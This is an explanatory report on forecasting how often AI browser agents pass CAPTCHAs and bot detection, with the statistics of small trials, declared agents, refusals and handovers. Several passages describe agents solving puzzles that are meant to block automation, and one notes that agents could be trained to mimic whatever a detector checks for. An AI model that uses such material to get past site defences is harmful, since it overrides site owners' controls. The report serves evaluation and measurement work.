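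Both university studies also found that a detector could identify far more agents than existing defences stopped. In Wang and colleagues' test, Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents. False alarms are one reason a website might set its defences cautiously. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 visitors are agents, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the people. It will flag 99 people, so more than half of the visitors it flags will be people.

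### Refusal, handover and declared agents

Sometimes an agent fails a CAPTCHA because it doesn't try. According to Anthropic's documentation for using Claude Code, its coding agent, with a browser, Claude pauses at a login page or CAPTCHA and asks the user to deal with it. Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes a safety system that can mark an action the model proposes as allowed, blocked, or needing the user's confirmation. The user's settings can also affect when an agent stops. Anthropic's help pages say that Claude in the browser side panel works continuously by default and stops only when something needs approval, but users can switch to a different mode.

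A forecaster can't predict what an agent will do from such documents alone. Fayolle and colleagues found that Anthropic's browser extension, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved the CAPTCHA in their test. This doesn't contradict the current documentation, because they tested an earlier version in a different setup, but it shows that one company's agents may attempt a CAPTCHA in one setting and hand it over in another.

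When agents refuse to attempt puzzles, a detection system can look better than it is. In Roundtable's comparison, hCaptcha showed a puzzle when it flagged a possible bot, and Roundtable counted the session as detected unless the agent solved the puzzle. Many agents refused to try, but Roundtable says most of them could easily solve the puzzles when they did, so it describes hCaptcha's result as an upper bound.

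Whether an agent identifies itself can also affect whether a website lets it in. Some agents use Web Bot Auth, an emerging system for attaching a cryptographic signature to requests so that a website can verify who operates the agent. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent identifies itself with signed requests. Wang and colleagues point out that taking part is voluntary and that several of the agents they tested don't. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of those agents, Manus, which is in its directory of verified bots. Wang and colleagues suspect that Cloudflare recognised Manus because it identified itself. If so, its failure is not evidence about its ability.

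In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent solved the CAPTCHA, but Cloudflare Turnstile left it waiting indefinitely on a verification page. The researchers think this was probably due to the technical details of the agent's web requests, and practice at solving puzzles would not change those. It could also help an agent to identify itself as one, since the owner of a ticketing site may be happy for a customer's agent to book a train.

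### Recording refusals and failures separately

A study that reports only how many CAPTCHAs an agent solved doesn't separate the ones it refused to try from the ones it tried and failed to solve. The invented results below are for two agents that each encountered 100 CAPTCHAs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined or handed to the user | 0 | 50 |
| Attempted and failed | 60 | 10 |
| Solved | 40 | 40 |
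| Solved, as a share of all CAPTCHAs | 40% | 40% |
| Solved, as a share of attempts | 40% | 80% |

The overall rate suits a user who wants to know how often the agent will get through unaided. But the two agents have very different prospects, because B's overall rate could rise from 40% to 80% without any improvement in the model if its developer had it try every puzzle. This assumes that the puzzles B declined were no harder than the ones it tried, so a study should also record which types an agent declines. If the user steps in and solves the puzzle, the study should count a handover, even if the agent then completes the rest of the task.

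Detection adds a further outcome, because a site can reject a visitor who gave the right answer. Let *a* be the share of CAPTCHAs the agent attempts, *s* the share of those it solves, and *u* the share of solved cases in which the site lets it in. It then gets through in a share

*p* = *a* × *s* × *u*

of all cases. For agent B, *a* is 50% and *s* is 80%. If *u* is 25%, it gets through 10% of the time. Solving every puzzle it attempts would raise that only to 12.5%, while a decision by the site to admit declared agents could raise it to 40%. A benchmark gain is at best evidence about *s*.

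Researchers can observe all three shares on a website they run themselves. On other sites, *u* is harder to measure because a site may not show why it stopped a visitor, or may never finish loading. Fayolle and colleagues recorded some timeouts separately from blocked visits, which at least keeps those unexplained failures from being counted as detections.

### Defenders change their systems

Companies that sell bot detection change their systems because agents have started to pass, whereas OSWorld's maintainers change its tasks to correct mistakes. Liu and colleagues did the same as the companies when they designed new puzzles around agents' weaknesses. Such changes can lower an agent's pass rate even as its ability improves. In the formula that relates scores to ability, an agent whose ability equals a system's difficulty passes half the time. If the loading is 1 and the agent's ability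 rises by one unit, it will pass 73% of the time if the system stays the same, but only 27% of the time if the defenders also raise the difficulty by two units.

Some changes remove the puzzle altogether. In *Enabling a safe agentic web with reCAPTCHA*, Zhen and Hamilton (2025) explain Google's changes to its system using two cases. In one, 10,000 customers each send an agent to buy one item. In the other, a single reseller sends 10,000 agents to buy the whole stock. A system that only detects automation would treat both as the same attack. Google is therefore building models that also take into account an agent's identity, actions and apparent intent, and says it already identifies and labels agent traffic.

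For high-risk cases, Google has introduced a challenge in which visitors scan a code with a physical phone to show that a person is present. Zhen and Hamilton say such challenges are meant to be too expensive for AI to pass at scale, but they are announcing their own company's product and give no test results. Still, scanning a code with a phone is a different kind of task from picking out traffic lights, so an agent's success with picture puzzles is a poor guide to how it will do on the phone check.

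Agents also change, so evidence that detection works goes out of date. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably during a four-month study, and Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser signals vary over time. Rmus and colleagues concede that a detector that catches today's standard agents may not keep working, because developers could train agents to imitate whatever behaviour it checks for.

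## How much direct testing does a prediction need?

Agents and the systems they use both keep changing, so a forecast based on old scores can be out of date before anyone uses it. A small trial of the current agent on the new task is often the easiest way to check the forecast. Twenty attempts can't give a precise success rate, but they can show that a forecast is badly wrong.

### What twenty attempts can rule out

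Suppose an agent fails all 20 independent attempts at a new kind of puzzle. Its true success rate *p* could still be above zero, because an agent with that rate has a (1 − *p*)²⁰ chance of failing every time. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

A forecast of 70% is then no longer plausible, but 10% is still possible. With no successes in five attempts, the upper limit on the success rate would be 45%. Lowering it to 5% would take about 60 failures in a row.

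The usual formula for error bars fails here. It is *q* ± 1.96√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of attempts. If an agent fails all 20 attempts, the interval is exactly 0%, which wrongly implies that the agent can never succeed. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson score interval or a Bayesian one.

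If an agent succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its true success rate runs from 5% to 36%. If it succeeds in 10 of 20, the interval runs from 30% to 70%, which is too wide to separate two agents of similar strength. Halving the width takes about four times as many attempts.

### Adding the trial to the forecast

A forecaster who also has a benchmark-based forecast can treat it as if it were a number of earlier attempts. If the forecast is *f*, its weight is *w* attempts, and the trial produces *k* successes in *n*, the combined estimate is

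(*wf* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

If a 70% forecast is given the weight of 5 attempts, it counts as 3.5 successes in 5. If the agent then succeeds in 3 of 20 real attempts, the combined estimate is 6.5/25, or 26%, with a standard Bayesian 95% interval of about 11% to 44%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related model to stabilize results from tasks with few questions.

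The weight matters a lot:

| Weight of the 70% forecast | Estimate after 3 successes in 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 attempts | 15% |
| 5 attempts | 26% |
| 20 attempts | 42.5% |
| 50 attempts | 54% |

Some evidence from medicine suggests that combining a small trial with the usual pattern for the type of task predicts better than the trial alone. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) used pilots of 30 people to forecast how accurate a prediction method would be in a full study. The average error was 0.180 (on a correlation scale) when the forecast also used the usual pattern, and 0.274 when it only repeated the pilot's result. Part of that improvement came from adjusting for the full study's larger size, an adjustment that has no equivalent in a trial of a finished agent.

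### Choosing the weight from past errors

The weight should depend on how wrong the forecasting method has been before. If *e* is its typical error (the root mean square) on tasks it had not seen, the matching weight is

*w* = *f*(1 − *f*)/*e*² − 1.

For a 70% forecast, a typical error of 10 points gives a weight of 20 attempts, and an error of 19 points gives about 5. The seven earlier comparisons between OSWorld and CAPTCHA scores had a typical error of about 30 points, which justifies a weight of little more than one attempt. That would lower the combined estimate to 18%. Seven comparisons from five models are limited evidence, but a weight of 20 would be hard to defend. The OSWorld scores were also about 20 points higher than the CAPTCHA scores on average, so a forecaster should probably lower the forecast as well as its weight.

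The past errors have to come from tasks the method had not seen. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a method that predicts an average from the items that make it up becomes perfect once it has seen them all. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest. On 35 of 49 benchmarks, the median error was below 15% of the score, or about 10 points on a score of 70%. But other scores on the same benchmarks remained visible, so errors on an untested task type are likely to be larger.

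Zhou and colleagues tested their demand ratings more severely by leaving out whole benchmarks. The average AUROC fell to 0.75, but predicted success rates stayed within about 4 percentage points of the actual rates on average. This is encouraging for forecasts of how often a model will succeed, at least for language models answering questions.

### Why twenty attempts at one puzzle are not enough

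These calculations assume independent attempts, but 20 failures on the same picture are close to a single piece of evidence about the puzzle family. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the scenario, the task within it and each attempt at that task. For CAPTCHAs, these could be the puzzle family, the individual puzzle and one try at it.

The same problem arises between families. GPT-5.4's success rate varied so much between Song and colleagues' puzzle families that 20 attempts at just one of them could have given a false picture of its average. Statisticians measure the loss of information by the design effect,

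1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of attempts per family and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between families. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts they are worth.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. For these templates, ρ was about 0.74, but for software tasks grouped by project it was only about 0.04.

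GPT-5.4's scores on Song and colleagues' ten families imply a ρ of about 0.37, and those of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 imply values between 0.2 and 0.4. With a ρ of 0.37, a trial of 20 attempts is worth the following:

| Families | Attempts on each | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 15 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 |

If the 3 successes in 20 attempts came from four families, the trial should count as about 8 attempts, which raises the combined estimate from 26% to 36%.

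Testing one family of tasks can't show how much families differ. When Qiu drew all 40 software tasks from one project and estimated the uncertainty from those tasks alone, the intervals never contained the true score. Using ρ estimated from ten earlier systems fixed this, and using only three worked nearly as well. A forecaster can likewise estimate ρ from older agents' CAPTCHA results.

The trial should also vary the interface and the harness, unless the forecast specifies them. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 OSWorld tasks through a simple harness and through Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Codex scored higher at low reasoning effort (75.6% to 61.8%), but the simple harness scored higher at medium effort (75.6% to 67.6%). A trial in one harness would have missed the difference of 8 to 14 points and which harness scored higher.

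### More runs or more tasks?

Enlarging a trial by rerunning the same tasks may add very little information. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on the 50 tasks. The model fully completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four of the five, and six in none.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains how to separate the two sources of variation. With *n* tasks and *T* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

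σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of one task. Extra runs shrink only the second term. In Astra's results about 94% of the variance was between tasks. If the 50 tasks are a random sample of a larger family, one run gives a standard error of about 4.7 points and five runs reduce it only to 4.6. Spending the same 250 attempts on 250 different tasks would reduce it to 2.1.

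Repeating a test is more useful when an agent is less consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found that GPT-5 had mixed results on about 42% of tasks over ten runs. They also found that removing the randomness from a model's choice of words didn't make its results fully repeatable. In *GUI-HARVEST* (2026), between 11.8% and 20.4% of desktop tasks, depending on the model, switched between a zero and a positive score over three runs.

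A stable average can hide tasks that switch between passing and failing. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran 278 interface tasks twice, and no model's pass rate moved by more than 1.4 points. Yet when GPT-5.4 mini used the Browser Use framework, about 9% of its verdicts changed between the two runs. Predicting whether an agent will complete a particular task therefore requires repeated runs of that task.

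### Choosing tasks for a small trial

Spreading a trial across kinds of task also works well on existing benchmarks. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks from ten agent benchmarks, plus a 15th that used other agents' results. With only 20% of the tasks run, taking some from every category gave the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. Running GPT-5.2 Codex on 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gave a score within 0.8 points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47.

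When AI judges picked the tasks that looked hardest, the agent failed 53.0% of them, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. Picking tasks this way is good for finding weaknesses, but the success rate on them is a poor guide to performance on the family as a whole.

Choosing tasks carefully can reduce the error further if other agents' results are available. Aggarwal and colleagues used such results to pick 50 of 295 OSWorld tasks, then used those 50 to estimate the score of an agent whose results had not informed the selection. The average error was about 2 points. With 49 or 51 tasks it was about 4 points, so the lower figure is partly due to luck.

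*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that the best R² for predicting full scores from a subset of tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.65 when the agents used a harness absent from the earlier data. On Online-Mind2Web it was negative, which is worse than guessing the average score for every agent. Predicted rankings stayed much more accurate, with correlations around 0.9. A trial may therefore show which of two agents is better even when it is too small to show how good either one is. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) also allows for leaving a close comparison unresolved.

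*PACE* (2026) notes that methods of this kind work within a single benchmark. They make a trial on a new type of task cheaper once such tasks exist, but they can't replace the trial.

### When one step decides the outcome

An untested task may be only one step in a longer job. Suppose an agent has to pass a puzzle before it can book a hotel. It passes the puzzle 35% of the time and, once through, finishes the rest 90% of the time. It completes

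0.35 × 0.90 = 31.5%

of bookings. A benchmark without such puzzles might have suggested 90%. Perfecting the rest of the booking would add only 3.5 points, whereas doubling the pass rate on the puzzle would double the total to 63%. If the job had two such puzzles and the agent's chances on them were independent, it would complete only 11%.

The forecaster should therefore spend most of the trial on the untested step. If the agent passes that step 3 times in 20, the Wilson interval for its success rate is 5% to 36%. The interval for the whole booking is then roughly 5% to 32%, however well the benchmark measures the other steps. The untested step no longer limits the success rate if the user solves the puzzle, so the forecast has to specify whether the agent works alone.

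### A procedure

The example below is a forecast of GPT-5.4's success on a new sliding puzzle, shown on a test page that the forecaster runs.

1. Name the prediction and the distance. Here it is a level, the share of puzzles solved on the first try in a stated harness, for a new design in a family that OSWorld does not cover.
2. List the demands of the task, such as finding the gap by sight, dragging a piece precisely and submitting the answer.
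3. Find measured tasks that share those demands. GPT-5.4 scored 68.5% on one set of slider puzzles and 13.5% on another, and both are closer to the new task than office work is.
4. Give an interval as well as a best guess. The two scores suggest about 41%, with a range at least as wide as the gap between them. Treating half that gap as the typical error gives a weight of about 2 attempts, though two results are a weak basis for it.
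5. Record the forecast, its weight and the rules of the trial before anyone sees a result. A forecaster who picks the weight afterwards can move the estimate a long way towards a preferred answer.
6. Run the trial on 20 different puzzles and combine the results. If the agent solves 12, the estimate is (0.41 × 2.2 + 12)/22.2, or about 58%.

The forecaster should also look at the failed runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns that a run can finish without a genuine attempt at the task. Counting these runs separately shows whether a low score might be easy to fix.

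### When a trial is impossible or improper

Some websites forbid automated visitors, so testing an agent on them without permission would break their rules. Other tests would have real consequences, such as buying 20 tickets or sending 20 payments. Sometimes the task doesn't exist yet. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies forecasts made from a written description alone, and recommends them for deciding what to test first, not as a replacement for testing.

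The forecaster can ask the site's owner for permission or a test page, or build a substitute, though a substitute won't reproduce everything about the real site. Aggarwal and colleagues limited their OSWorld tasks to 295 after checking which ones depended on the internet, which makes runs easier to repeat but removes some of the live web's unpredictability. With a copied CAPTCHA page, the forecaster can measure how often an agent attempts and solves the puzzle, but not how often the real site would then let it in.

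Suppose an agent attempts every puzzle on the copy and solves 70%. If the real site admits between 25% and 100% of visitors who solve its puzzle, the agent will get through between 17.5% and 70% of the time, and more attempts on the copy won't narrow that range. A forecaster can still predict that the agent will solve about 70% of such puzzles when the site lets it try.
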